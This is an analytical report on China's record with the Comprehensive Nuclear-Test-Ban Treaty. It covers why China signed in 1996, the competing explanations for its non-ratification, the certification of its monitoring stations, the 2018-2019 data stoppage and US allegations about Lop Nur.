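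Two passages repeat the arguments from Geneva. China accepted verification in line with the treaty but opposed any abuse of verification, including espionage, that infringed its sovereignty. China also stated that, as long as other countries kept huge nuclear arsenals and threatened to use them first, its supreme national interests required it to keep its own nuclear weapons safe, reliable and effective.

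The phrase "supreme national interests" echoes the treaty's withdrawal clause. During the talks, the United States, Britain, France and Russia had tied the reliability of their weapons to that clause. China's wording gives it grounds to make the same argument later, though it does not threaten withdrawal.

### Had China come to accept the ban?

The official explanation is that China signed because it believed in the treaty's aim. CISAC gives China's "consistent stand" in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons as a major reason. This explains little, because if the stand was consistent, China also held it while carrying out 45 tests, the last six of them after the pledge to conclude a treaty.

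China gave better signs of conviction by arguing from the beginning against any permitted yield and by stopping its tests before the law required it to. Opposing a permitted yield also served China's interests, though, since its rivals had better laboratories and would have gained more from small tests. Sha himself seems to have been persuaded, since the CTBTO reports that in May 2009, when he was a UN under-secretary-general, he gave his personal view that China should ratify, but his government may not have shared his belief in the treaty.

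### Was the test series finished?

The dates fit this explanation well. China's diplomats repeated the target of 1996 and made clear that they meant no earlier. In the summer of 1994 Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, then chairman, tried to table a complete draft so that the talks could end by the following spring. China, France and Britain opposed him. Johnson writes that the French and Chinese militaries were pressing for the talks to end no earlier than September 1996. In 1996 China held its last test, announced its moratorium and signed within eight weeks.

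France followed the same course more openly. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight final tests and promised to sign the treaty afterwards. France stopped after six, in January 1996, and later signed.

None of the four writers saw China's test plans, however, and its engineers may have fitted their programme to the diplomats' date, rather than the diplomats choosing a date to suit the tests. China publicly named 1996 with six of its tests still to come. A completed series also explains only why China was able to sign, because it could have stopped testing without signing and kept its freedom to start again.

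China's view of nuclear weapons may have made signing easier still. In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, Lewis (2004) counts about 80 deployed warheads, all for land-based missiles, and no tactical nuclear weapons. He infers that Chinese leaders thought deterrence depended little on the size, configuration or readiness of a force. Leaders who thought this way would have seen less value in another round of tests. A small arsenal can also reflect a shortage of money or technical trouble, but the inference, if correct, would help to explain why China settled for so few tests.

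### What refusal would have cost

In *Social States*, Johnston argues that China signed out of concern for status. He distinguishes three ways in which membership of an institution can change a state's behaviour: its officials may copy what others do, conform to win approval and avoid shame, or change their minds. He attributes the signature to the second. The treaty limited China's weapons programme while its rivals were ahead, so considerations of power alone would not have favoured signing.

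Zou's account, as CISAC presents it, supports him on this point. She writes that China wanted to keep up with the trend of the modern world and needed a peaceful environment for economic growth. It announced the moratorium partly to convince others that it would sign on time. As an officer defending her government, she had good reason to emphasize principle and little reason to admit that China was also adapting to outside expectations, so this admission is more credible than the rest of her explanation.

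By 1996 China also stood out. After January it was the only recognised nuclear power still testing, and in September the General Assembly approved the treaty with only India, Bhutan and Libya voting against, according to an account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Refusing to sign would have put China alongside those three countries, after it had publicly promised for three years to help finish the treaty by the end of 1996.

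The criticism China faced for its tests was often mild. The UN Disarmament Commission responded to the May 1995 test with what Johnson calls "ritualistic expressions of regret". Consumers boycotted French exports that summer, but Johnson describes nothing comparable against Chinese goods. If Johnston is right, Beijing was influenced more by fear of disapproval than by the disapproval it had met.

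His argument also depends on how much China gave up by accepting the ban. If China still needed tests, only something like status can explain why it gave them up. If it didn't, a modest concern for reputation would have been enough, and the signature is weaker evidence of how far status can move a state against its interests. There is too little evidence on the test programme to settle whether China still needed tests.

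A comparison with India partly explains China's decision. Both countries entered the talks in 1994 without having decided to join. India faced at least as much pressure in the final months, but it refused to sign. It had carried out only one explosion, in 1974, and the treaty would have closed off its option to develop nuclear weapons while five other states kept theirs. China had already carried out 45 tests and was recognized as a nuclear power. Reputation seems to have decided the matter for China because signing required it to give up comparatively little.

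## Why China has not ratified: official statements and rival explanations

When China signed the test ban treaty in 1996, it promised to promote ratification, and for about twenty years its officials said its own was on the way. They described a parliamentary procedure but did not explain why it was taking so long. There are four main explanations. China may be waiting for the United States, its weapons establishment may want to keep the option of testing, China may gain little from ratifying while India and others stay out, or the procedure may have stalled.

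### The Senate vote of October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, responded by demanding two unrelated treaties, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. The Senate finally considered the treaty in October 1999 and spent only 13 days on it. On 13 October it voted 48 in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 votes needed for ratification (USIS, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. An attempt to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001, had failed that day.

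Just before the vote, the Carnegie Endowment (1999), a Washington think tank, predicted that neither Russia nor China would ratify if the United States did not, and that India would not sign unless China ratified. Russia ratified in 2000, but China has not ratified and India has not signed.

In China's first response to the vote, on 14 October, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Zhang Qiyue said that China deeply regretted the result and would "accelerate the process of ratification", Wilkison (1999) reported from Beijing for Voice of America in *China-US-Test Ban*. Later that month, President Jiang Zemin told President Chirac that China aimed to get the treaty ratified, according to the Acronym Institute's journal, Disarmament Diplomacy.

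Sha Zukang, who had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, told the state newspaper China Daily that ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would "facilitate" it. He also accused the United States of signalling that it would sign treaties and then not ratify them (agency report of the interview in The Independent, *Chinese negotiator*, 1999). Critics could now make the same complaint about China, which has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it.

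China gave up little by making these promises. Diplomats told CBS News that the Senate had given China a chance to take the moral high ground from the United States. A government in that position would promise to ratify whether or not it meant to, so the statements of October 1999 are poor evidence of China's intentions.

### The official line since then

The treaty went to China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), in 1999, according to *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*, a news agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In *Arms Control and Disarmament* (2000), a white paper chapter, the Chinese government said it had completed its preparations and formally submitted the treaty. It said it was still committed to early ratification despite the US Senate vote and the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan. The government mentioned the submission again in a December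 2002 white paper, which the Acronym Institute published, this time saying the treaty had gone to the NPC's Standing Committee.

China's promises to ratify were strongest in the next few years. At a conference in Vienna in September 2003, its ambassador, Zhang Yan, said the government would do its utmost to have the NPC finish the ratification process "at an early date". Another delegate said China was doubling its efforts because of events in North Korea and Iran. The conference's secretary-general, Wolfgang Hoffmann, expected ratification sooner rather than later, but China's Foreign Ministry would not say when.

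In September 2005 the government said in another white paper, excerpted by China Daily (2005), that it was "working vigorously" on the domestic procedures for ratification. Three weeks later Ambassador Zhang Yishan, head of the Chinese delegation, told a conference on the treaty's entry into force that the work was proceeding "in a serious and orderly fashion" (Zhang, 2005).

In November 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao jointly committed to pursue ratification "as soon as possible", in a statement printed by the state magazine Beijing Review (2009). Four years later, Pang Sen, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control, told a conference on the treaty's entry into force that the government would keep pushing the National People's Congress's deliberations forward. He was confident that China would "never become the obstacle" to the treaty (Pang, 2013). In September 2017,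 China's delegation was still promising to do its utmost for "China's ratification of the Treaty" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security*, 2017).

Two years later the delegation left that promise out. Fu (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Fu Cong, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, repeated that China would not be an obstacle but did not mention the NPC or China's own ratification. Geng (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Amb. Geng Shuang, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, did the same.

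The anniversary statements follow this pattern. In October 2025, ahead of the treaty's thirtieth year, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "firmly supporting the treaty" and of preparing to carry it out (Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025)). China's report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in April 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), has four paragraphs on the test ban. In them, China supports early entry into force, confirms its moratorium and describes its payments and stations, but does not mention ratification.

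On the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, a reporter asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about it. She called the moratorium a "historic contribution" to the conclusion of the treaty and again supported the treaty's early entry into force, but did not say whether or when China would ratify it (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*, 2026).

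Until 2017, China routinely promised to keep working on ratification. That promise is missing from a handful of later texts spread over seven years. The omission is unlikely to be an accident, though it does not prove that Beijing has decided against ratifying. The remaining assurance, that China will not be an obstacle to the treaty's entry into force, is weaker. China is already an obstacle in the plain sense, because it is one of nine states whose ratification is still needed. Its officials probably mean that China would not be the last to hold out, which commits it to nothing until most of the others have ratified.

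### Has the procedure stalled?

China's official position is closest to the procedural explanation, in which the government has done its part and the National People's Congress, the legislature, has been considering the treaty for 27 years.

China's record on other agreements makes this hard to believe. By the time of the October 2000 white paper, it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted several international inspections under it. In 1998 it had ratified new rules on landmines that states had agreed on only two years earlier. If China could approve inspections of its chemical industry within a few years, it could have dealt with the test ban treaty too. The Communist Party also controls both the government and the legislature, so the treaty can stay in the legislature this long only if the leadership allows it.

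Hoffmann offered a better version of this explanation in 2003, when he said that the Chinese needed "a broad consensus" to ratify and that he felt it was evolving. If he was right, some part of the state objected, and that disagreement caused the delay in the NPC. We would then need to know who objected and why, which the procedural explanation leaves out.

### Waiting for the United States

Sha is the best witness for this explanation. In *US can untie the nuclear knot*, published in China Daily, Sha (2014) wrote that when people asked him why the NPC hesitated, he answered, "Personally I think it is because of US behavior." He firmly believed that China would "definitely follow" if the United States ratified. He pointed out that the United States had carried out 1,032 tests and China 45, and he took the Senate's refusal as a sign that the United States wanted to keep its nuclear superiority.

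Sha knew the subject and the officials very well, and a state newspaper is unlikely to have printed a view that embarrassed the government. But he no longer spoke for the government, and blaming the United States suited Beijing. He had also said in 2009 that China should ratify, which gave him a reason to present its ratification as easy to obtain.

The Chinese delegation had already contradicted him in Vienna in 2003, when it said that "Ratification is not connected with American ratification" and expressed hope that China's ratification would help persuade the United States. If Beijing believed this, it had a good reason to ratify first, but it has not done so in the 23 years since.

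The dates mostly fit Sha's account. Britain and France ratified in April 1998, while the treaty was before the American Senate, but China did not. The next chance for American ratification came under Obama. In September 2009 the United States returned to the conference on entry into force for the first time in a decade, though a two-thirds majority in the Senate looked difficult to win (Kyodo News' *CTBT conference opens in N.Y., U.S. rejoins for 1st time in decade* (2009)). Two months later Hu made his joint commitment with Obama. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again, and China has not ratified it.

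However, a China determined not to ratify could have behaved the same way in both periods, because it would have had no reason to refuse openly while the US Senate was refusing to approve the treaty. The two periods show only that the prospect of American ratification was not enough to get China to ratify.

American refusal to ratify cannot by itself explain why China's language on ratification changed. President George W. Bush's administration declared that it would not seek ratification, yet China's promises in 2003 and 2005 were as strong as ever. The Trump administration took the same position, and by 2019 China had dropped the promise.

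Fu raised a new concern when he complained that a "certain big power" was also claiming it would resume nuclear testing if necessary. A state that expects its rival to test again has more reason to keep its own freedom to test, which lends some support to the military explanation.

### Keeping the option to test

The Arms Control Association's *Russia, China, U.S. Allies Condemn Senate Defeat of Treaty* (1999) reports that the nuclear weapons establishments of Russia and China had long opposed the treaty, "presumably" because they depended more on testing than the United States, which had an advanced programme for maintaining its weapons without tests. This is thin evidence, because the association names no Chinese official and is guessing at the reason. Russia also ratified the treaty the following year, so opposition from a country's weapons establishment does not always prevent ratification.

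Still, the motive makes sense. China has data from far fewer tests than the United States has, and computer models of warheads rely on such data. Ratifying would also make the treaty harder for China to leave than it is as a signatory.

The growth of China's arsenal since about 2020 has made the military explanation more plausible. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, accused China of having "massively expanded" its arsenal "without transparency" (TAG24's *China responds to nuclear test allegations from the US*). He was arguing for a new treaty that would include China, which gave him a strong reason to stress the growth.

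But independent observers also describe an expansion of China's nuclear forces. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* calls China's November 2025 white paper its first statement on nuclear policy since the rapid expansion became public. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) says the white paper gives only a limited rationale for a large-scale build-up. China maintains that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires. In its April 2026 report, it says it is improving early warning, missile penetration and rapid response.

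China had already gone more than twenty years without ratifying before the recent build-up, so the build-up cannot be the original cause. It may explain why the promises stopped, but Fu's statement dates from September 2019, before the build-up was widely known. Beijing could already have been planning it, but that is a guess.

A larger arsenal doesn't necessarily need new tests either, because China can build more warheads of a design it has already tested. Tests become valuable if its engineers want new designs, such as lighter warheads that let one missile carry several, but the public statements don't make clear whether they do. Lewis's reading of Chinese leaders in 2004, one reason for thinking that testing matters little to Beijing, is hard to apply to a government that is enlarging its force so quickly.

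The American and military explanations are compatible, and together they fit the record better than either does alone. As long as the United States has not ratified, Chinese leaders do not have to decide whether to overrule their weapons scientists. They can support the treaty abroad, keep the scientists content and blame Washington for China's failure to ratify.

### India and the other holdouts

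China insisted in Geneva that the treaty should not take effect without India, so India's absence from it might be one reason China has not ratified. After the Senate vote, diplomats told CBS News that China's immediate concern was a nuclear arms race between India and Pakistan. China's ratification would not bind India, and if Carnegie was right that India was waiting for China, the two might be waiting for each other.

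In October 1999, ten days before the US Senate rejected the treaty, India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, said that a consensus was building in his country. The day after the vote, Foreign Minister Jaswant Singh said that India would not "stand in the way" of the treaty's entry into force. If China cared most about binding India, it had a reason to ratify then and increase the pressure, but it did not. A defender of this explanation could reply that the Senate had just removed most of the pressure on India, and that China could not have restored it alone.

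China has also said less about India than we would expect. At the 2025 conference on entry into force, Israel linked its ratification to monitoring and security in the Middle East, and Egypt linked the treaty's prospects to wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Bjertén 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*). China has not publicly tied its ratification to India in this way. Campaigners at the conference said Chinese officials did not appear to have encouraged North Korea to join.

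The larger weakness is that having little to gain would explain indifference better than it explains 30 years of holding back. While the treaty is not in force, ratification would bring no inspectors to Lop Nur, and it would win China praise and put pressure on the United States. Britain, France and Russia all ratified without waiting for India. China's refusal to do the same suggests that its leaders see some disadvantage in ratifying, perhaps losing an easy way out of the treaty or giving up a bargaining position with Washington.

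### Events that would separate the explanations

American ratification would be the most useful test of these explanations, followed by Indian ratification. The table shows what China would probably do in each case.

| Reason for staying out | If the United States ratified | If India then ratified too |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the United States | Ratify within a few years | Would already have ratified |
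| Keeping the option to test | Find new reasons for delay | Still delay |
| No gain while India stays out | Wait, and name India | Ratify |
| Stalled procedure | Continue at the same pace | Continue at the same pace |

If the United States ratified and China did not, outsiders would still struggle to say why. China could point out that India had not ratified, either sincerely or as an excuse, and only India's ratification would show which. If China ratified before either country, that would count against every explanation except the procedural one, because it would at least show that the other obstacles were weaker than they had looked.

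We would learn much less from an American return to testing, though it may be more likely. The Korea Times reports that both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. If one of them did and China followed, it might be because China's weapons scientists had been waiting for the opportunity, or because its leaders were unwilling to show restraint alone. But if China kept its moratorium while others tested, that would be strong evidence against the military explanation.

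## China's monitoring stations: certification and data

The CTBTO announces each certification of a Chinese monitoring station, so outsiders can follow the stations' progress even though they cannot see how far the test ban treaty has got in China's legislature. Because China can have a station certified without ratifying the treaty, the certification dates are evidence of how much outside checking Beijing will accept when no law requires it.

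### The twelve facilities

The treaty assigns China 11 stations and one laboratory. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* gives their current status, and the table adds their certification dates.

| Code | Type | Place | Status | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS12 | Primary seismic | Hailar | Certified | 27 November 2017 |
| PS13 | Primary seismic | Lanzhou | Certified | 27 November 2017 |
| AS20 | Auxiliary seismic | Baijiatuan (Beijing) | Installed | |
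| AS21 | Auxiliary seismic | Kunming | Installed | |
| AS22 | Auxiliary seismic | Sheshan (Shanghai) | Installed | |
| AS23 | Auxiliary seismic | Xi'an | Installed | |
| IS15 | Infrasound | Beijing | Under construction | |
| IS16 | Infrasound | Kunming | Certified | August 2025 |
| RN20 | Radionuclide | Beijing | Certified | 8 December 2017 |
| RN21 | Radionuclide | Lanzhou | Certified | December 2016 |
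| RN22 | Radionuclide | Guangzhou | Certified | 13 September 2017 |
| RL6 | Radionuclide laboratory | Beijing | Planned | |

China's account differs on two of these. In its April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China had completed every facility except the Beijing infrasound station, for which it was still choosing a site. The CTBTO lists that station as under construction. One of the two accounts may be out of date, or China may have given up an earlier site.

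The disagreement about the laboratory is probably only about wording. The CTBTO calls it "planned", but when its head visited Beijing in November 2023, the CTBTO reported that China's National Data Centre already housed the laboratory, which still needed certification. China says the laboratory takes part in international exercises that compare results on test samples.

China has finished half of its facilities, and the certified half is more useful for detecting tests. It includes both primary seismic stations and all three radionuclide stations, while four of the six unfinished facilities are auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request.

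### From site survey to certification

A survey team first checks whether the place named in the treaty suits the instruments. A seismic station needs firm rock away from traffic and industry, and an infrasound station needs shelter from the wind. Engineers then prepare the site, build the station and fit the equipment. The CTBTO counts a station as installed once this work is finished and testing can start, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

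Next, the CTBTO and the station's operator sign a contract for testing and evaluation. During this phase, the station must send data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where staff judge how well it performs, according to the CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*. If the station meets the technical requirements and its data prove reliable, the CTBTO certifies it.

After certification, operators of primary seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations can sign a second contract to run and maintain them. The CTBTO had such contracts for 170 certified stations and gas-measuring systems by 2025, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). But host countries pay to run and maintain auxiliary seismic stations, and the CTBTO's regular budget covers only authenticating and transmitting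 the data.

The 98 per cent standard for data applies to certified stations in general, including the radionuclide stations. It allows a station to lose about a week's worth of data a year.

The test phase makes certification a political step as well as a technical one, because a government must let the station's data leave the country. Without certification, it can still build and staff a station and use the data only at home.

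### Working stations with no link to Vienna

By September 2013 ten of China's 11 stations were operating, but none had been connected to the International Data Centre. The Lanzhou radionuclide station had detected radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its operator, Meng Lei of the Gansu provincial disease control authority, later said that the readings had helped to inform local people (CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016)). The station could therefore detect radioactivity at least two years before it sent any data to the centre.

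This makes engineering an unlikely reason for the delay. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* quotes an unnamed former CTBTO analyst as saying that China had been especially wary of sharing radionuclide data. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the wariness would make sense, since radionuclide data can confirm that an explosion was nuclear and seismic data alone cannot.

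In August 2013, within days of becoming head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo travelled to China and met Zhang Yulin, a deputy minister of defence. The two sides agreed that China's stations would begin to send data. Military officers were also present at later milestones. In December 2016 Zerbo met General Feng Danyu of the equipment development department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Feng told him that the first certification of a Chinese station would show the outside world China's positive attitude to the treaty.

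Health, environmental and earthquake agencies run the certified stations whose operators the CTBTO names. The generals' presence suggests that the armed forces still had a say in whether the data could leave China. It also fits the idea that the weapons establishment has slowed China's movement toward the treaty, although China has never explained how it reached the decision.

Xu Guangyu, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, told the newspaper that sharing the data would put pressure on North Korea, which had carried out its third nuclear test that February, and push the United States to endorse the treaty. Both effects would serve Chinese interests without requiring China to ratify, which helps explain why China could become more cooperative in Vienna while the treaty remained before its legislature.

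Chinese station managers went to Vienna in September 2013 for two days of training, much of it on how to conclude the testing contracts. The CTBTO began receiving data from the Chinese stations on 1 January 2014, according to its *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014).

### Five certifications in a year, then a long gap

The CTBTO certified the first Chinese station, in Lanzhou, nearly three years later, in December 2016. By then five others were regularly sending data. It certified four more within three months in the autumn of 2017. According to *2017*, the CTBTO's news report on them, the two seismic arrays, each with nine sets of instruments, filled an important gap in the region's coverage. Zerbo called five certifications in a year "excellent work".

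In January 2018 Zerbo handed over the certificates in Guangzhou. According to CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi committed China to certifying more stations. On the same trip Zerbo visited the Beijing National Earth Observatory, which had an auxiliary seismic station still awaiting certification.

No further Chinese station was certified until August 2025, more than seven years after Wang's commitment. The pandemic probably explains some of the delay, because foreign technicians could hardly enter China for about three years, but it does not explain the delay in 2018 and 2019 or in the two and a half years after China reopened.

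The Kunming infrasound station ended the gap. CTBTO notices differ on whether its installation was celebrated in 2013 or 2014, but either way it was certified more than a decade later. The auxiliary stations had been ready for at least as long. In October 2025, China opened the certification process for two of them, at Xi'an and Sheshan, at a ceremony in the China Earthquake Networks Center (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry*, 2025). The other two, at Kunming and Baijiatuan, still have no announced date.

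Progress has tended to come with visits from the head of the CTBTO. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, travelled to China in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and raised the remaining certifications each time. This is partly because the head also goes to China to hand over certificates. But the first agreement to send data came out of such a visit, and the second round of certifications followed two years of visits.

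Both men praised China warmly. After his 2025 visit, Floyd wrote that the start of work on the two auxiliary stations demonstrated China's commitment to multilateralism, the Global Times reported. Such praise is weak evidence of China's intentions, and the dates are a better guide. The head of the CTBTO depends on host governments for data and cannot force them to provide it, so he has good reason to be generous in public.

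### The pace of the whole network

China was far behind when it began to send data, and it is still behind, though the comparison has become kinder to it.

| Date | Whole network | China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | More than 280 facilities sending data | None |
| December 2016 | 64 of 80 radionuclide stations certified | 1 of 3 |
| Early 2018 | More than 290 facilities certified | 5 of 12 |
| December 2025 | 307 of 337 facilities certified | 6 of 12 |

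The figure for early 2018 comes from the Arms Control Association's *Five Chinese Test Detection Stations Certified*. From then to the end of 2025, the whole network gained at most about 16 certified facilities. In 2025 the CTBTO certified only one station worldwide, the one in Kunming. Most of the facilities still uncertified are difficult cases, so a slow pace after 2018 was not unique to China.

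Unlike most of the network's uncertified stations, China's four auxiliary seismic stations appear to be complete. At the end of 2025, 28 stations were uncertified. Work had not started on 13, and seven more were still under construction or in contract negotiations. The other eight were complete and awaiting certification, including China's four if the country profile is up to date.

Cost is unlikely to explain this. China says it has been the second-largest contributor to the CTBTO's budget since 2020. Running four seismic stations costs little by comparison. Lack of ratification doesn't seem to slow station-building either. Russia completed its stations just after revoking its ratification. The United States, which like China has signed but not ratified the treaty, installed its last infrasound station in Antarctica in February 2026 and now awaits only its certification, according to CTBTO's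 *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*.

### The American claim of blocked data

In April 2020, the US State Department published a summary of its yearly compliance report, *Executive Summary of Findings on Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control* (2020), which listed China's lack of transparency among several concerns about Lop Nur. The department said this had included "frequently blocking the flow of data from its International Monitoring System (IMS) stations" to Vienna.

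The officials did not specify which stations, how often or for how long. Their summary mainly covers 2019, but the phrase about data is undated and could also refer to earlier years. They did not allege a violation either. They wrote that these activities "raise concerns", and the State Department defines a compliance concern as a matter in which it has not yet determined whether a violation has occurred. The passage appears under the heading of testing moratoria, which are political commitments, so the officials were not accusing China of breaking a legal duty to send data.

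*U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) quotes a different account, which a CTBTO spokeswoman gave the Wall Street Journal. She said that data from all of China's certified stations stopped in 2018, after the testing and certification process was complete. In August 2019 the CTBTO and the Chinese operators finished negotiating their post-certification contracts, and all five stations resumed sending data. The Independent, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the stations had sent data without interruption since then.

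The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggested. China's certified stations did stop sending data for at least the first seven months of 2019, the year the American summary mainly covered. The stoppage could have lasted as long as twenty months, since the spokeswoman didn't say which month it started. It began the same year Zerbo brought the certificates to Guangzhou.

The State Department and the CTBTO disagree about why the data was interrupted. The State Department's words "frequently" and "blocking" imply that somebody in China repeatedly decided to withhold the data. The CTBTO described one long interruption during contract negotiations. The State Department may have known of other interruptions, but it has not published any dates for them.

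Kimball, whose association campaigns for the treaty, wrote that the interruptions were a normal part of certifying the stations. The spokeswoman, however, said the interruption came after certification, when a station is supposed to be fully in service. In her quoted remarks, she did not say such gaps were usual elsewhere.

All five stations also resumed in the same month. At least four organisations were involved in running them: disease control authorities in Beijing and Gansu, an environmental monitoring centre in Guangdong, and the earthquake administration's geophysics institute, which helped to set up the two seismic arrays. If each had been arguing separately about its own contract, the stations would probably have resumed at different times. Somebody in Beijing seems to have handled the matter for all of them, and may have been bargaining over money or using the contracts as a reason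 to hold the data back. The public evidence does not show which.

China had the means to stop the data from reaching Vienna. Its two seismic arrays send their data there through a separate network run from the National Data Centre in Beijing. The authentication system shows whether anyone has altered the data, but it cannot ensure that the data arrive. Eight signatories manage their own part of the communications network this way, so the arrangement is not suspicious in itself.

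In the reply that Kimball quotes, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian praised China's contribution to the CTBTO and criticised American policy on testing, and did not explain the interruption. There is not enough public evidence to support either the State Department's "frequently blocking" or Kimball's "normal process". But China did let its best stations stop sending data for many months over a contract that it had the money and authority to settle sooner.

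### Was China obliged to send data?

The treaty's duties on stations and data do not apply until it enters into force. The former CTBTO analyst was therefore right to tell the South China Morning Post's source in 2013 that, until then, a signatory "has no legal obligation to provide data to anybody". The Arms Control Association nevertheless described China in 2018 as "treaty-bound" to have its 12 facilities certified.

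Before the test phase, sending data was entirely China's choice, and until 2013 it chose not to. During the test phase, stations had to send data to be certified, and their operators had signed contracts under which the CTBTO would evaluate the data. China could still have declined to seek certification.

The data interruption of 2018 and 2019 came after the testing contract had ended with certification and before the operators had agreed a contract for running the stations. China was therefore probably within its legal rights. It is less clear that it respected the spirit of the Security Council's 2016 request, which China had let pass, that states send data provisionally.

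Since August 2019 the operators have had contracts, which presumably commit them to running the stations to the CTBTO's standard. This is a firmer basis for the data than the goodwill it depended on before. But the contracts bind the operators, not the government, which is free to change its mind about the arrangement.

### How much data arrives now

The CTBTO publishes data availability by technology, not by country, so outsiders cannot compare China's stations with the rest. The 2024 averages show how the whole certified network performed against the 98 per cent standard.

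| Part of the network | Average data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Infrasound | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide, particles | 95.5% |
| Primary seismic | 87.8% |
| Radionuclide, gases | 87.3% |
| Hydroacoustic | 84.5% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 84.1% |

No monitoring technology met the standard. A Chinese station that lost a tenth of its data would be ordinary, and outsiders could not infer from the loss that China was hiding something. The stoppage of 2018 and 2019 stands out more because it affected five stations at once and lasted for months.

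The CTBTO's 2025 maintenance records give some idea of the condition of the Chinese stations. Technicians visited the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou. The Guangzhou station also needed an urgent purchase of equipment because it had malfunctioned or was at risk of doing so. Both seismic arrays were undergoing large-scale renovation. Stations in Japan, Canada, Australia and many other countries needed similar work, and equipment wears out after a decade or more of use.

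### What the stations could reveal about Lop Nur

None of China's 12 facilities is in Xinjiang, where the Lop Nur test site lies. The nearest certified seismic station, at Lanzhou, is roughly 1,400 kilometres from the site, and Hailar is about 2,500. The four auxiliary stations are all farther away than Lanzhou. Certifying them would help analysts locate earthquakes and explosions in eastern Asia, including North Korean tests, but it would add little to what the CTBTO can detect at Lop Nur.

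The monitoring network would detect a large explosion in China without data from Chinese stations. It detected North Korea's first three announced tests, in 2006, 2009 and 2013, before it had received any data from a Chinese station. China would therefore have gained little from cutting off its stations to conceal a test of, say, several thousand tons.

At the other extreme, a test with a yield of a few kilograms or tons would probably also go undetected at a station 1,400 kilometres away. The Chinese data matter most for events between these extremes, which produce a weak signal at a handful of stations. Another good array can then help to show where an event took place and whether it was an explosion. If China did want to hide something in 2018 or 2019, stations that sent no data would have helped it in this range, although foreign stations closer to Lop Nur were still recording.

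According to the CTBTO, the five stations resumed sending data in August 2019 and were still sending it in April 2020, about two months before the alleged test of 22 June 2020. The accusations of blocked data and of a concealed test therefore concern different periods, and the first does not support the second. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the signal on which the United States relies came from a station in Kazakhstan. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes Floyd's February 2026 statement that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. The network's threshold is about 500 tons, so his statement does not rule out a smaller explosion.

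The radionuclide stations can detect an underground test only if material escapes from the ground and drifts to them. Lanzhou is reasonably well placed to detect a leak from Lop Nur, because it lies to the east and winds at that latitude usually blow from the west. But only two of China's three radionuclide stations, Beijing and one other, can measure gases, which leak from an underground test more easily than particles do. If the other is Guangzhou, then Lanzhou, the best placed of the three, could detect only particles.

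### The missing facility agreement

The CTBTO's profile of China ends with the note "Facility Agreement to be concluded". A facility agreement is a treaty-like arrangement between the CTBTO and a country that hosts its stations. It sets rules for maintaining and upgrading the stations and gives the CTBTO legal privileges and immunities, including exemption from taxes and customs duties. This lets equipment clear customs faster, so technicians can repair broken stations sooner.

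China is one of 39 host countries, out of 89, that have not signed such an agreement or arrangement. The other 50 have signed one, and 42 of these are in force, though Indonesia's took effect only in 2025. The CTBTO can still work in China without one. Its technicians worked at two Chinese stations in 2025, and the seismic arrays are being renewed.

Without an agreement, China can decide on each visit and shipment case by case. If a customs office held back a replacement detector for six months, the CTBTO would have no agreed text to invoke and would have to ask the Foreign Ministry for help. The contracts with station operators do not replace an agreement, because a disease control centre in Lanzhou cannot grant foreign technicians immunity or waive import duties.

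A facility agreement would be an easy way for China to make its cooperation more dependable. It would cover only the monitoring stations and give nobody access to Lop Nur, and China could sign it without ratifying the treaty. China has been a member of the commission in Vienna for almost thirty years and is one of its main funders, so it has had plenty of time and opportunity to conclude one.

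## US allegations and Chinese denials, 2019 to 2026

The claim that China had blocked data from its monitoring stations was part of a longer US case about the Lop Nur test site. From 2019 to 2025, the US government made that case mostly in the compliance report that the State Department must send to Congress by 15 April each year. In February 2026, two State Department officials went further and directly accused China, in speeches, of conducting a secret nuclear test.

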